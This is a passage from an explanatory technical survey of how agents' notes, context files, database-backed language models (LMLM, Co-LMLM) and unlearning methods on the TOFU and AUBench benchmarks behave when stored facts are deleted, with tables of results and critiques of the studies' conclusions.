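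Old transcripts count as part of the environment if the agent, or a review process like dreaming, can still read them. The corrected note about the mountain came from transcripts, and a deleted note could come back the same way. Deleting such a note permanently therefore requires deleting the transcripts too.

### Solutions that the model wrote itself

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) studied notes of the first kind. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept running notes while solving a long series of problems. In the basic version, the model reads its notes, solves a problem, and then revises the notes to keep whatever seems useful, without being told whether its answer was right. A second version also retrieves the three most similar earlier problems, with the model's answers to them, and revises the notes before the model answers the new problem.

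One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, a solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Early in a series of 100 puzzles, GPT-4o wrote a short Python program that tries every combination. It saved the program in its notes and reused it from then on.

The researchers also ran the models with the same instructions but kept the notes empty. The last column below is for the version that fetches earlier problems. AIME is an American high-school mathematics contest.

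| Task and model | Plain prompt | Full instructions, empty notes | Full instructions, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10% | 19% | 99% |
| Game of 24, Claude | 12% | 10% | 14% |
| Balancing equations, GPT-4o | 50% | 88% | 99% |
| Balancing equations, Claude | 45% | 56% | 98% |
| AIME 2024, GPT-4o | 20% | 37% | 40% |

The difference between the last column and the middle one is an estimate of how much performance would drop if the notes were deleted. Suzgun and colleagues' headline results use the plain prompt as the baseline, so they include gains that came from better instructions rather than from the notes. For example, GPT-4o's score on 30 AIME problems doubled from 20% to 40%, but the notes account for only one of the extra correct answers.

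In the Game of 24, the notes raised GPT-4o's score by 80 points. The model could clearly write the program, since it did so without outside help. Without the notes, it usually tried to do the arithmetic itself instead of writing the program. Similarly, the language models in Phan and Nguyen's study had learned about Vietnam's new provinces but named them only if the question included a date.

The scores allow a rough estimate of what would happen if the notes were deleted halfway through, which the study didn't test. The weights don't change, so an agent that loses its notes is back where it was at the first puzzle. Suppose it solves 19% of puzzles before it finds the program and all of them afterwards. A final score of 99% then means it tried only about one puzzle before finding the program. In the basic version, GPT-4o scored 93%, which means it tried about nine. After a deletion, the agent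 should therefore need roughly one to nine puzzles to find the program again.

That estimate assumes GPT-4o would find the same approach again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never settled on a program for this task and kept calculating by hand, although it did find one for balancing equations. An agent that found a program quickly by luck might take much longer to find it again.

On AIME 2024, Claude used an average of 494 tokens per problem with empty notes, 1,035 in the version that fetches earlier problems and 1,831 in the basic version. These counts are evidence against Suzgun and colleagues' argument that notes also save effort in the long run because the model doesn't have to reinvent its methods. Deleting the notes would have made Claude's answers shorter, but three or four more of the 30 would have been wrong. On a set of engineering questions, deletion would have improved GPT-4o's score, which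 was 51.6% with empty notes and 44.0% in the basic version.

The most general notes may be the easiest to do without. *Continual-ARC*, a benchmark described in *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), gives agents small grid puzzles that come back later with new inputs. Each wrong answer or demonstration uses up part of a budget, so a useful memory reduces how much an agent uses when a puzzle returns. One of the three agents tested stored general advice and received it on almost every return, but it used no less of the budget. When the researchers told the agents to store one working program per puzzle, the agents achieved between 17% and 62% of the reduction that memory made possible. The model could presumably have produced the general advice without notes, but it had used part of the budget to find the programs and would have to do so again if they weren't stored.

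### Notes that repeat what the agent can read

Many coding agents start work with a context file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes a repository (the folder holding a project's code) and explains how to work in it. Developers can write the file or have the agent generate it from the code. If the file only repeats what the agent can find in the repository, removing it should do little harm.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, tested this in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They ran four combinations of agent and model on two sets of Python programming tasks. One set had 300 tasks from popular projects, and the other had 138 tasks from 12 less-known repositories whose developers had written context files. The agents worked on both sets with no context file and with one generated by a model. On the second set, they also worked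 with the developers' own files.

Generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, and both differences could easily be chance. They raised the cost by 20% and 23% respectively. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could also be chance, and raised the cost by up to 19%. On this evidence, deleting either kind of file would not measurably change how often the agent solves its tasks.

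The researchers then looked at how long the agents took to reach a file that needed changing. Most of the context files contained an overview of the repository, but the agents didn't reach the file any sooner with one. They could list and search the folders themselves. One model wasted steps looking for the context file and rereading it, although its text was already in the context.

Specific instructions did affect agents' behavior. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it otherwise. Deleting such a line changes how an agent works even if its code passes the same tests. If that line was the only record of a team's preference, the agent cannot recover the preference.

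The success scores couldn't show that kind of loss, because they measure only whether the code passes. The study also covers only Python, and Gloaguen and colleagues point out that models may know its common tools from training. When the file was missing, the models may in some cases have relied on knowledge in their weights rather than on the repository. The extra cost isn't settled either, because *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions earlier work in which such files made OpenAI's Codex agents more efficient.

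A summary is more useful when the original is too big to read. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 build a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 internal files of a software company it had bought, and then asked 25 questions about the files. According to 机器之心, Claude met 53% of the grading criteria when it could only search the files and 61% when it also had the wiki, and the wiki reduced its token use by about 20,000 per question. Deleting the wiki would undo those gains and discard the work of the 128 sessions that built it, but every file would remain.

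The gap was larger on 24 questions about company mergers, at 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. More than half of these questions needed information from several documents. The gap disappeared on a task where most answers could be found in a single document. In one case, Claude turned 115 kilobytes of documents into a 203-kilobyte wiki, so there was little point in keeping the summary.

### Notes that nothing can replace

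Suppose a user tells an agent once, in conversation, that a client doesn't want calls before ten. The agent saves the instruction, and someone later deletes both the note and the transcript. The agent has then lost the instruction, because the weights never held it. The same happens if the agent notes that a supplier refused a discount in March and the records of that exchange are later deleted. The agent could ask again, but the supplier might give a different answer.

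Similarly, in Anthropic's database test, the model could query the database any number of times but learned the correct answer to each question only once. When instructed to record only failures, it discarded confirmed answers that it couldn't get again, which may be part of why the instruction hurt performance so much.

Losses of this kind are easy to overlook because they cause no error. An agent that has forgotten the client's preference about when to be called will call at nine without noticing the mistake, whereas a failed build would show it that it had forgotten how to build a project.

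For someone who wants information removed, the notes an agent can recreate are the bigger concern, because deletion completely removes only the irreplaceable ones. An agent can rewrite a general fact from its weights, which is the backflow problem seen with the medical exam questions. If a user deletes an agent's summary of a salary spreadsheet but leaves the spreadsheet in a folder the agent can open, the agent can read the salaries again.

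### Slower, or unable

A test run straight after a deletion can't show whether an agent has lost an ability or only its shortcut. If the estimate for the Game of 24 is right, GPT-4o would solve about one puzzle in five just after losing its notes and nearly all of them ten puzzles later. A tester who stopped after the first few puzzles would conclude that it had lost the ability.

Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, suggests comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks, and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. To study deletion, it would help to add a third agent that loses its notes once and can then write new ones. If it regains its old accuracy, the deletion led to a delay and some failed attempts. If its accuracy stays as low as that of the agent wiped between tasks, the notes probably held something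 it can't recover, or it hasn't rediscovered the method yet.

Coding agents without shared notes can end up relearning the same facts. In *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, Dolezal (2026) examined 107 sessions on one software project for Dosu, a company that sells such memory. In one session, an agent's tests failed because a package was present but not compiled. Agents had to learn that build requirement in 59 of the sessions, across 40 different tasks. They worked it out each time, but had to repeat the effort.

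## A language model trained to keep its facts in a database

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights on every word of the text, so the weights pick up many facts that an agent may later also have in its external memory. Researchers at Cornell University have tried to prevent this overlap by training small models to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes these models. The conference version (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) is titled *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* and keeps the abbreviation LMLM.

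Software fills the database with facts from the training text, in this case Wikipedia, and not with records of what users did. In an LMLM, the database entry should be the only copy of a fact, so deleting the entry should remove the fact altogether. In the earlier notation, the aim is to lower A_off, the score with memory disabled, while keeping A_on high.

Zhao and colleagues try to move only specific knowledge out of the weights, leaving common knowledge in them. They illustrate the difference with a sentence about Napoleon's birth in Ajaccio, Corsica, to Letizia Bonaparte. It is common knowledge that a person like Napoleon had a mother, who gave birth to him at some place and time. The exact date, the town and the mother's name are specific knowledge. Common knowledge helps a model with sentences about almost anyone, so it belongs in the weights. Specific knowledge is useful in only a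 few contexts but takes up a lot of the weights' limited capacity.

### One sentence, from training to deletion

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." Before training, a separate language model called the annotator goes through the text and inserts a lookup in front of each specific fact:

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

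The software also copies the part in brackets into the database. Each entry has an entity (Napoleon), a relation (Birth Date) and a value (the date). The researchers had GPT-4o mark up a small sample of documents, filtered out the worst lookups, and trained an 8-billion-parameter annotator on the rest. They filtered because GPT-4o had each whole passage as input, so it sometimes inserted lookups that a model writing one word at a time would have no basis for making. The annotator then processed about three billion tokens of Wikipedia and produced 54.6 million entries.

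Next, the LMLM trains on the marked-up text by predicting each token from the ones before it. The training minimises

L(θ) = − Σ m_t · log p_θ(x_t | x_<t).

Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is all the tokens before it, and p_θ is the probability that the model gives to the right token. The factor m_t is 0 for the value inside a lookup and for the marker that closes it, and 1 for everything else. The date appears twice in the marked-up sentence. The copy inside the brackets has m_t = 0, so failing to predict it does not add to the loss. The second copy does count towards the loss, but the model can repeat the date it has just read. Training therefore teaches the model to write the lookup and copy the result, and does little to make it memorise the date.

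When a user later asks for Napoleon's birthday, the model writes "Napoleon was born on", then a marker that opens a lookup, then "Napoleon" and "Birth Date". The software compares the meaning of this request with that of the database entries and scores their similarity, with 1 being a perfect match. If the best entry scores at least 0.6, the software inserts its value into the context, and the model continues writing from there. Otherwise, the software inserts "unknown".

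Deleting the entry doesn't change the weights, so the model will still query the database for Napoleon's birth date. If no other entry is close enough to the query, the lookup returns "unknown". But Wikipedia mentions the date in more than one article, and the annotator doesn't always label a relation the same way. The 54.6 million entries use 8.5 million different relation names, so the date might also be stored under "Date of Birth" or "Born", and a complete deletion has to remove those entries too.

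### Accuracy with the database

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 to 382 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. For each LMLM, they also trained a conventional model of the same size on the same text, but without lookups. These are the results for the largest pair, alongside Llama 2 7B, a conventional model about 18 times their size.

| Test | Conventional, 382M | LMLM, 382M | Llama 2 7B |
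|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 14.0% | 31.9% | 34.0% |
| T-REx | 52.0% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| PopQA, rare subjects | 22.7% | 50.8% | 29.2% |

FactScore is the share of statements in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a sentence such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", where the answer is "actor". The LMLM's biggest gain was on the PopQA questions, which are the ones about little-known subjects from the set that Mallen and colleagues built.

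On five tests of general language understanding, the LMLM averaged 37.8% and the conventional model 37.7%, where guessing would give 30.7%. Moving facts to the database did not visibly lower the scores, but both models were only about seven points above guessing, so the scores had little room to fall.

An ordinary model can also search Wikipedia while it answers. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, four retrieved passages per question. It scored 37.5% on PopQA, compared with 52.0% for an LMLM of the same size, but on T-REx it scored 75.8% and the LMLM scored 58.7%. Looking facts up can therefore make a small model more accurate whether or not its weights also store them. These scores don't measure the effect of deleting a fact.

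### Deleting invented authors

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion with TOFU, a benchmark that trains a model on invented authors and then measures whether it can forget some of them. They deleted the database entries for 5% of the material. Afterward, the system's answers about the deleted authors did not differ significantly from those of a model that had never been trained on them (p above 0.05, the benchmark's usual threshold). The system's performance on everything else did not fall. A model treated with NPO, an unlearning method that changes the weights, became worse at other questions.

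The result is encouraging, but it covers an easy case. The test used Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model that the researchers converted with some extra training on lookups. Its weights already held many real-world facts, but couldn't have held any about the test's fictional authors. The test therefore shows that the masked training keeps new facts out of the weights, but not what happens to a real fact that the training text repeats many times.

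The model's prediction error on the facts about the authors also supports the narrower conclusion. The error fell quickly under ordinary training, which suggests memorisation, but stayed high throughout the masked training.

### An audit with three states

If a system still gives a deleted fact, the TOFU score doesn't show whether the answer came from the weights or from another database entry. Raeesi and Roed (2026) distinguished these two sources in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* by asking the same questions in three states.

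| State | Entry for the fact | Lookups |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | Present | On |
| DEL-ON | Deleted | On |
| DEL-OFF | Deleted | Off |

They write a fact as f = (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object, as in (Geri Halliwell, Famous For, Spice Girls). Y(f, c) is the model's answer in state c. Parametric leakage, meaning a correct answer from the weights, is

L(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-OFF) = o, and 0 otherwise.

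Retrieval-mediated correctness is

R(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-ON) = o and Y(f, DEL-OFF) ≠ o, and 0 otherwise.

If the model answers "Spice Girls" with lookups off, the fact has leaked from the weights, and L = 1. If it gives that answer only with lookups on, it must have used a remaining entry, so L = 0 and R = 1. The average of L over many facts is A_off from the earlier sections, and the average of R is close to A_del − A_off, the part of the memory's contribution that survives deletion.

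The audit used the 382-million-parameter LMLM that Zhao and colleagues had released. It covered 100 facts from the released database and 12 small databases that Raeesi and Roed built about countries, politicians and sports. For each fact, they deleted its entry and any other entry that stated it under an alternative name. They asked the model about every fact in six ways, including direct questions and sentences to complete.

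This gave 12,228 deletion tests, but they cover only 2,038 target entries, each with six wordings. With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in 14 tests (0.11%).

### Answers from neighbouring entries

With lookups on, more answers survived, and the number depended on what else was in the database.

| Database | What it contains | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, lookups on |
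|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Facts from Wikipedia | 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | One plain entry per fact | 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | Facts under alternative names | 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | Base, plus similar entries with other answers | 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Base, plus other entries with the same answer | 33% | 13.6% |

In one Noise example, the researchers deleted the entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. Another entry gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of government of the "Government of United States". The deletion left this entry in place because its subject and relation were different, and the lookup for the capital found it. The entry preserved the deleted information, much as the summaries preserved planted secrets after the original messages were gone. In the matching Collision example, the nearest remaining entry was about the country's largest city, and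 the model answered "New York City".

The 13.6% averages very different results. For countries, between 23% and 46% of the answers survived, depending on the wording. No answers survived for politicians, but the model had also scored zero on that database before any deletion. Without the politicians, the Noise figure rises to about 21%.

These rates are probably higher because the audit's software was set to insert the closest entry even when none was similar enough. That may explain why even the Base databases had survivors, since the closest entry will sometimes have the same value by coincidence.

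| If no entry is close enough, the software | Likely answer after a deletion |
|---|---|
| Inserts "unknown" | No answer, or an invented one |
| Lets the model continue without a lookup | Whatever the weights supply |
| Inserts the closest entry anyway | A neighbour's value, right or wrong |

Changing this setting wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an entry about the seat of government may well still match a request for the capital. Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting everything within a certain similarity of the target. That could also remove a lot of material that should be kept, as it did when Ohrimenko deleted chat messages by similarity, and would very likely remove the entry on the largest city. Raeesi and Roed also suggest storing alternative names and phrasings as pointers to one record, so that deleting the record disables them all.

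The 0.7% for the released database is the most realistic figure, but it comes from 100 facts and four surviving answers. The researchers leave an audit at the full scale of 54.6 million entries to future work. A database of that size would probably contain many more near-duplicates than their small databases.

### Whether the weights are really empty

The 0.11% seems to show that the weights hold almost nothing that was in the database. There are several reasons for doubt.

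Even with every database entry present, the model got only about 33% to 46% of answers right. On three of the 13 databases, which supplied almost a quarter of the tests, it scored 1% or less. Facts that the model can't give even when they are in the database are a poor test of deletion.

The scoring may also have missed some leaks. An answer counted only if it matched the expected one exactly, so a sentence containing "Paris" would fail if the expected answer was "Paris". Raeesi and Roed also report what share of the expected words appeared anywhere in the output. For sentences about countries in the Base database, no answer matched exactly with lookups off, but the outputs contained an average of 18% of the expected words. Some of those words were probably correct answers inside longer text. For the released database, the share never exceeded 5%, so leakage may be low for typical Wikipedia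 entries and higher for famous facts about countries.

It's also unclear how freely the model could answer from its weights. The audit describes one example in which a lookup in DEL-OFF returned "unknown". If the software put that word into the context, the model would have been less likely to answer from its weights, because it was trained to copy whatever a lookup returns.

The audit's biggest gap is that it didn't include a conventional model of the same size, trained on the same text. Such a model would also fail on many of these questions, because it would have too few parameters to memorise much of Wikipedia. Without its score, nobody can tell how much of the 0.11% is due to the LMLM's training and how much to its size.

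Zhao and colleagues made this comparison on other questions. With its database switched off, their 382-million-parameter LMLM scored 38.5% on T-REx, while the conventional model scored 52.0%. The LMLM therefore lacked some of the knowledge that ordinary training would have given it, but it still scored about three quarters as high. Its FactScore was 12.8%, almost as high as the conventional model's 14.0%.

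A model can answer a T-REx question correctly without having stored the fact, because the sentences contain hints and an answer counts if the right word is among the first five. For example, a model that has learned only which words usually follow "is an Indian" will sometimes write "actor". The 38.5% is therefore not the share of facts held in the weights. The conventional model could guess in the same way, so the 13.5-point difference between the scores is better evidence of what the training kept out of the weights than either score alone.

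### Co-LMLM

In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a second Cornell design with the same purpose, which looks up facts using lists of numbers instead of words. They trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters to produce a marker wherever they need a fact. The software takes the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at that marker, finds the stored fact with the most similar list, and inserts that fact's text. The model learns to match its requests to facts by training on questions that a separate model has written about each fact.

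This removes the need to fit every fact into an entity, a relation and a value. The Wikipedia database grew to about 240 million entries, and adding a collection of educational web pages raised the total to 2.2 billion. With the web pages in its training text, the 360-million-parameter version scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. That was about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are both much larger but older models. On TOFU, deleting entries worked as well as it had for the earlier design.

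Feldman and colleagues tested what the weights held by preventing the model from producing the marker, so it had to answer without lookups. They also trained conventional models of the same size on the same text, providing a comparison that the audit lacked. These are the results at 360 million parameters.

| Test | Training text | Conventional | Co-LMLM, lookups on | Co-LMLM, lookups off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
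| PopQA, rare subjects | Wikipedia | 16.2% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
| PopQA, rare subjects | Wikipedia and web | 18.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |
| TriviaQA | Wikipedia | 7.5% | 31.4% | 6.0% |
| TriviaQA | Wikipedia and web | 18.6% | 36.9% | 9.2% |
| T-REx | Wikipedia | 46.3% | 47.4% | 27.4% |

Feldman and colleagues cite the drop in score when lookups are turned off as evidence that knowledge has moved out of the weights. On PopQA with Wikipedia, the drop is 33 points. But the conventional model scored only 2.7 points more than Co-LMLM did without lookups. A model this small learns few rare facts under either kind of training, so most of the 33 points come from facts in the database that the weights wouldn't have held anyway.

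The effect of the training is clearer on tests where the conventional model had learned something. On TriviaQA, a set of general quiz questions, the conventional model scored 18.6% after training on the web pages, and Co-LMLM scored half that without lookups. On T-REx, the gap was 19 points. So the training keeps facts out of the weights, but far from all of them, assuming Co-LMLM's remaining correct answers aren't mostly guesses.

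FactScore gave the opposite result. Without lookups, the Wikipedia version of Co-LMLM scored 18.7% and the conventional model scored 10.0%. FactScore measures the share of statements that are true, so a model could raise its score by writing vaguer biographies. The researchers don't investigate whether this happened.

### What stays in the weights

Some knowledge stays in the weights by design. The instructions for marking up Co-LMLM's training text exclude anything so well known that nobody would search for it, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The model learns these facts in its weights, as an ordinary language model would, so the database has no entry to delete. The date of the Battle of Gettysburg, however, does go into the database.

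Grammar, reasoning and general methods also stay in the weights. A database can hold Napoleon's date of birth but not the ability to work out his age from it. The original LMLM's database also leaves out anything that doesn't fit the form of entity, relation and value, such as an explanation of why Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Co-LMLM can store longer phrases, but it still needs facts with clear boundaries. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some specific knowledge also remains in the weights.

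A model's lookups can reveal information about a person. In the original design, the training loss includes the entity and the relation but not the value, so the model is trained to produce the lookup but not the answer. When Zhao and colleagues asked one of their models for a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, it first looked up his "Position". The model may have learned that he plays a sport, or inferred it from his name. In a more sensitive case, a model might learn to look up a person's "Prison Sentence". Deleting the entry would remove the length of the sentence, but the lookup would still suggest that the person had received one.

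Mistakes in the markup leave other facts in the weights. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check passages from 25 Wikipedia articles, and it found that the annotators had missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. The language model trains on those missed facts as ordinary text. Some of the written questions also revealed facts that should have been hidden, which the researchers say puts knowledge into the weights.

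### Larger models

A miss rate of 2.6% may be harmless in a small model if most facts appear only a few times in its training data. Zhao and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model learns a fact poorly unless the fact appears at least a few hundred times. If a fact appeared 10,000 times in a large training collection, and the annotators missed 2.6% of the mentions at random, the model would be trained on about 260 mentions without a lookup, which might be enough to memorise the fact. Famous facts would then be the hardest to remove from the model, as they are from ordinary agents.

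Adding the web pages to the training text raised the conventional model's TriviaQA score from 7.5% to 18.6%, and Co-LMLM's score without lookups from 6.0% to 9.2%. The added text put more knowledge into both models' weights, but much less into Co-LMLM's. Two training collections at one model size are too few to predict what would happen in a model a thousand times larger.

Both groups describe their experiments as small and leave larger ones to future work. The largest model either group trained from scratch has 382 million parameters. The strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested held nearly all the Wikipedia facts in question, so at that scale there would be far more knowledge to keep out of the weights.

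Large models also go through further training before release to learn to follow instructions and hold conversations. The text used at that stage also contains facts, which would enter the weights unless developers marked them up in the same way. Co-LMLM has an added difficulty because its database is indexed by the model's own internal states. Further training changes those states, so the model's requests may no longer match the stored entries. Feldman and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

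## Invented authors taught to a model, then removed from its weights

Removing a fact from an ordinary model's weights requires unlearning, which researchers often test on invented people. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 in all. One of these authors is Raven Marais, whose father was a lawyer and whose mother was a zoologist.

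### A known starting point

In a trial with 50 invented authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and often used words like "echoes" and "tides" in their book titles. To avoid such patterns, which a model might already have learned in training, the researchers chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance. They then fine-tuned existing models (trained them a little further) on the questions and answers.

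Because the authors are invented, a model can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. The fine-tuning is also short enough to repeat without the authors in the forget set, which produces a model that never learned about them, for comparison. Producing such a model for a real person mentioned on the web would require retraining a large model from scratch.

The benchmark asks for the removal of 2, 10 or 20 authors. To test whether a model still favours the right answers, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio for each question:

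R = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of the right answer, reworded)

Each probability is adjusted for the answer's length. A model that has learned about the author gives the right answer a higher probability, so its ratio R is low. The unlearning passes if a statistical test can't distinguish the unlearned model's ratios from those of the never-taught model (p above 0.05).

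### Three methods

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, raises the model's prediction error on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers prediction error. Since the error has no upper limit, the training keeps changing the weights even after the answer is gone, and the model soon produces gibberish. Three other methods are designed to limit this. Below, L_F is the average error on the forget set, L_R is the average error on the retain set, and p_old and p_new are the model's probabilities before and during unlearning.

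Gradient difference raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set:

L_GD = −L_F + L_R

KL minimisation also raises the error on the forget set, but it keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to what they were before:

L_KL = −L_F + KL(p_old ‖ p_new), averaged over the retain set

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes each forget-set answer less likely than it was in the original model, and pushes less hard as the answer becomes rarer:

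L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), averaged over the forget set, where r = p_new(answer) / p_old(answer)

The strength of NPO's push against an answer is proportional to 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. This equals 1 at the start. With β = 0.1, it falls to about 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less likely than before. A 33-token answer becomes that unlikely when each token becomes half as likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this weakening slows the collapse into gibberish, and they got reasonable results even when removing half of the TOFU authors.

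The three formulas make certain answers less likely, which *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "unlearning", classes as suppression. None of them refers to a model that never learned the facts, so a model can do well on the training objective and still behave quite differently from such a model.

### Damage to other knowledge

Maini and colleagues tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know". None passed when used to remove two authors. When the methods were used to remove more, some of the resulting models passed but were unusable. After KL minimisation, Llama 2 7B answered a question about Marais's plans with "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running".

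A model that writes like this can pass the test because it may give similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, as a model never taught about the invented authors does. Forgetting scores therefore mean little without a measure of what else the model can still do. In one run of gradient difference, the model lost much of its knowledge of the other invented authors and some of its knowledge of real authors, while its general knowledge hardly changed.

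### Giving the model a memory again

In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues changed only the models' weights, whereas the joint method in the medical study also changed memory. They then tested the edited models inside an agent. Their benchmark, AUBench, adds a Mem0 memory store and 800 offline web pages to TOFU. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on TOFU's invented authors, then used each of the three methods to remove ten authors, who account for 200 questions. The other 3,800 questions form the retain set.

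They scored answers by the words they share with a reference answer:

F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

These are the scores, in percent, for the models without memory or search.

| Weights only | Llama, forget set | Llama, retain set | Qwen, forget set | Qwen, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.8 | 50.2 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| Gradient difference | 43.5 | 48.7 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
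| KL minimisation | 47.9 | 50.4 | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 27.0 | 34.4 | 21.9 | 24.7 |

KL minimisation on Qwen produced the lowest forget-set score, 16.8%, but mostly by damaging the model generally. The forget-set score fell by 26.8 points and the retain-set score by 24.3, so only about 2.5 points of the drop were specific to the ten authors. On Llama, the same method had very little effect. Gradient difference on Qwen was the most selective, lowering the forget-set score by 22.7 points and the retain-set score by 11.4.

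NPO did a lot of damage on both models, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The formula the researchers give for NPO has no term to protect the retain set, and they ran it for ten rounds of training and the other methods for five.

Next, they gave the unlearned models access to memory, or to both memory and search.

| Method | Sources added | Llama, forget set | Llama, retain set | Qwen, forget set | Qwen, retain set |
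|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Memory | 44.7 | 69.7 | 22.0 | 52.6 |
| KL minimisation | Memory | 45.9 | 71.2 | 30.1 | 48.8 |
| NPO | Memory | 32.1 | 46.9 | 27.5 | 51.6 |
| Gradient difference | Memory and search | 18.8 | 26.1 | 14.5 | 45.3 |
| KL minimisation | Memory and search | 19.1 | 28.5 | 36.9 | 63.0 |
| NPO | Memory and search | 15.8 | 23.3 | 18.3 | 52.8 |

With search alone, every score fell on both sets. After unlearning with gradient difference, Qwen gave an empty reply to more than half of the questions and scored about 5%. These results therefore can't show whether an agent would look up what its model had unlearned.

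The clearest case of apparent recovery is KL minimisation on Qwen, where the forget-set score rose from 16.8% to 30.1% with memory and to 36.9% with memory and search. Search can't explain the second rise, because the agent used the search tool for only one of the 200 questions. The weights and the memory store were the same in both conditions, so the most likely cause is the change in the prompt that came with the tool. The retain-set score also rose, by 14 points, with almost no searches, so these scores can evidently change a lot without any new information.

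### Whether the memory held the forgotten authors

Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restores access to the forgotten knowledge. They describe a web collection with records for all 200 authors and 4,000 facts in TOFU, and say they built the memory from the same profiles. But they write in the caption to their overview diagram that the memory and the web pages "contain no record of the forget entity". If the caption is right, the memory could not have restored access to that knowledge.

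The scores fit the caption better. Averaged over the three methods, memory raised Llama's score by about 18 points on the retain set and 1 point on the forget set, and Qwen's by about 26 and 7 points. If the store covered all 200 authors, the two sets should have gained similar amounts, unless the unlearning also made the models worse at using records about the ten authors. With memory and search, Qwen also gave more replies such as "no information" on the forget set than on the retain set. After KL minimisation, the rates were 7.5% and 0.2%.

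One example suggests the opposite. The researchers asked Qwen, after unlearning with NPO, how Marais's early life had shaped the author's writing. Without memory, the model didn't mention the parents' jobs, but with memory it correctly said that Marais's mother was a zoologist, which is hard to guess. A record about Marais would explain this. But the weights may also have kept the fact, since the same model still scored 31.0% on questions about the authors' parents, compared with 46.1% before unlearning. Or the store may have returned a record about another author whose parent was a zoologist.

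### How a score can rise without the fact

One TOFU question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". Here are the F1 scores for two possible replies.

| Reply | Correct? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance | No | 84% |
| Historical Fiction | Yes | 33% |

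The wrong reply scores far higher because it uses the same sentence as the reference. Records about other authors could have raised Qwen's score in the same way. GPT-4 wrote all the TOFU answers in much the same style, so the model could copy the wording of a record about one author when answering a question about another. This would help most if unlearning had damaged the model's ability to write normal answers. KL minimisation damaged Qwen more than any other method damaged either model.

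Models that have never learned about the authors also get fairly high scores for word overlap. Maini and colleagues used ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the answer in the same order. Llama 2 7B scored 36% before learning about the authors and 98% afterwards, while Microsoft's Phi-1.5 went from 44% to 87%. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reports 42% on two authors for a Llama 2 model that had learned only about the other 198.

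Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested in *OpenUnlearning* how well such scores separate 30 models that had learned the forget set from 30 that hadn't. A randomly chosen model that had learned it scored higher than a randomly chosen one that hadn't 79% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

ROUGE recall doesn't penalise extra words as F1 does, so these figures can't serve as a baseline for AUBench. But AUBench must have its own baseline, and Qwen's 16.8% may have been below it. If so, the rise to 30.1% could simply mean that Qwen was writing normal sentences about Marais again, but still without the facts.

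Searching the memory store for the ten authors' names would be the quickest way to settle the conflict. The researchers also logged what the agent retrieved for each question, so they could check whether any record about the right author came up. To measure recovery, they would need to run a model that was never taught about the authors, using the same memory. They describe such a reference model in AUBench, but their tables give no scores for it. They would also need to count correct facts, such as a mention that the author is a zoologist, instead of shared words.

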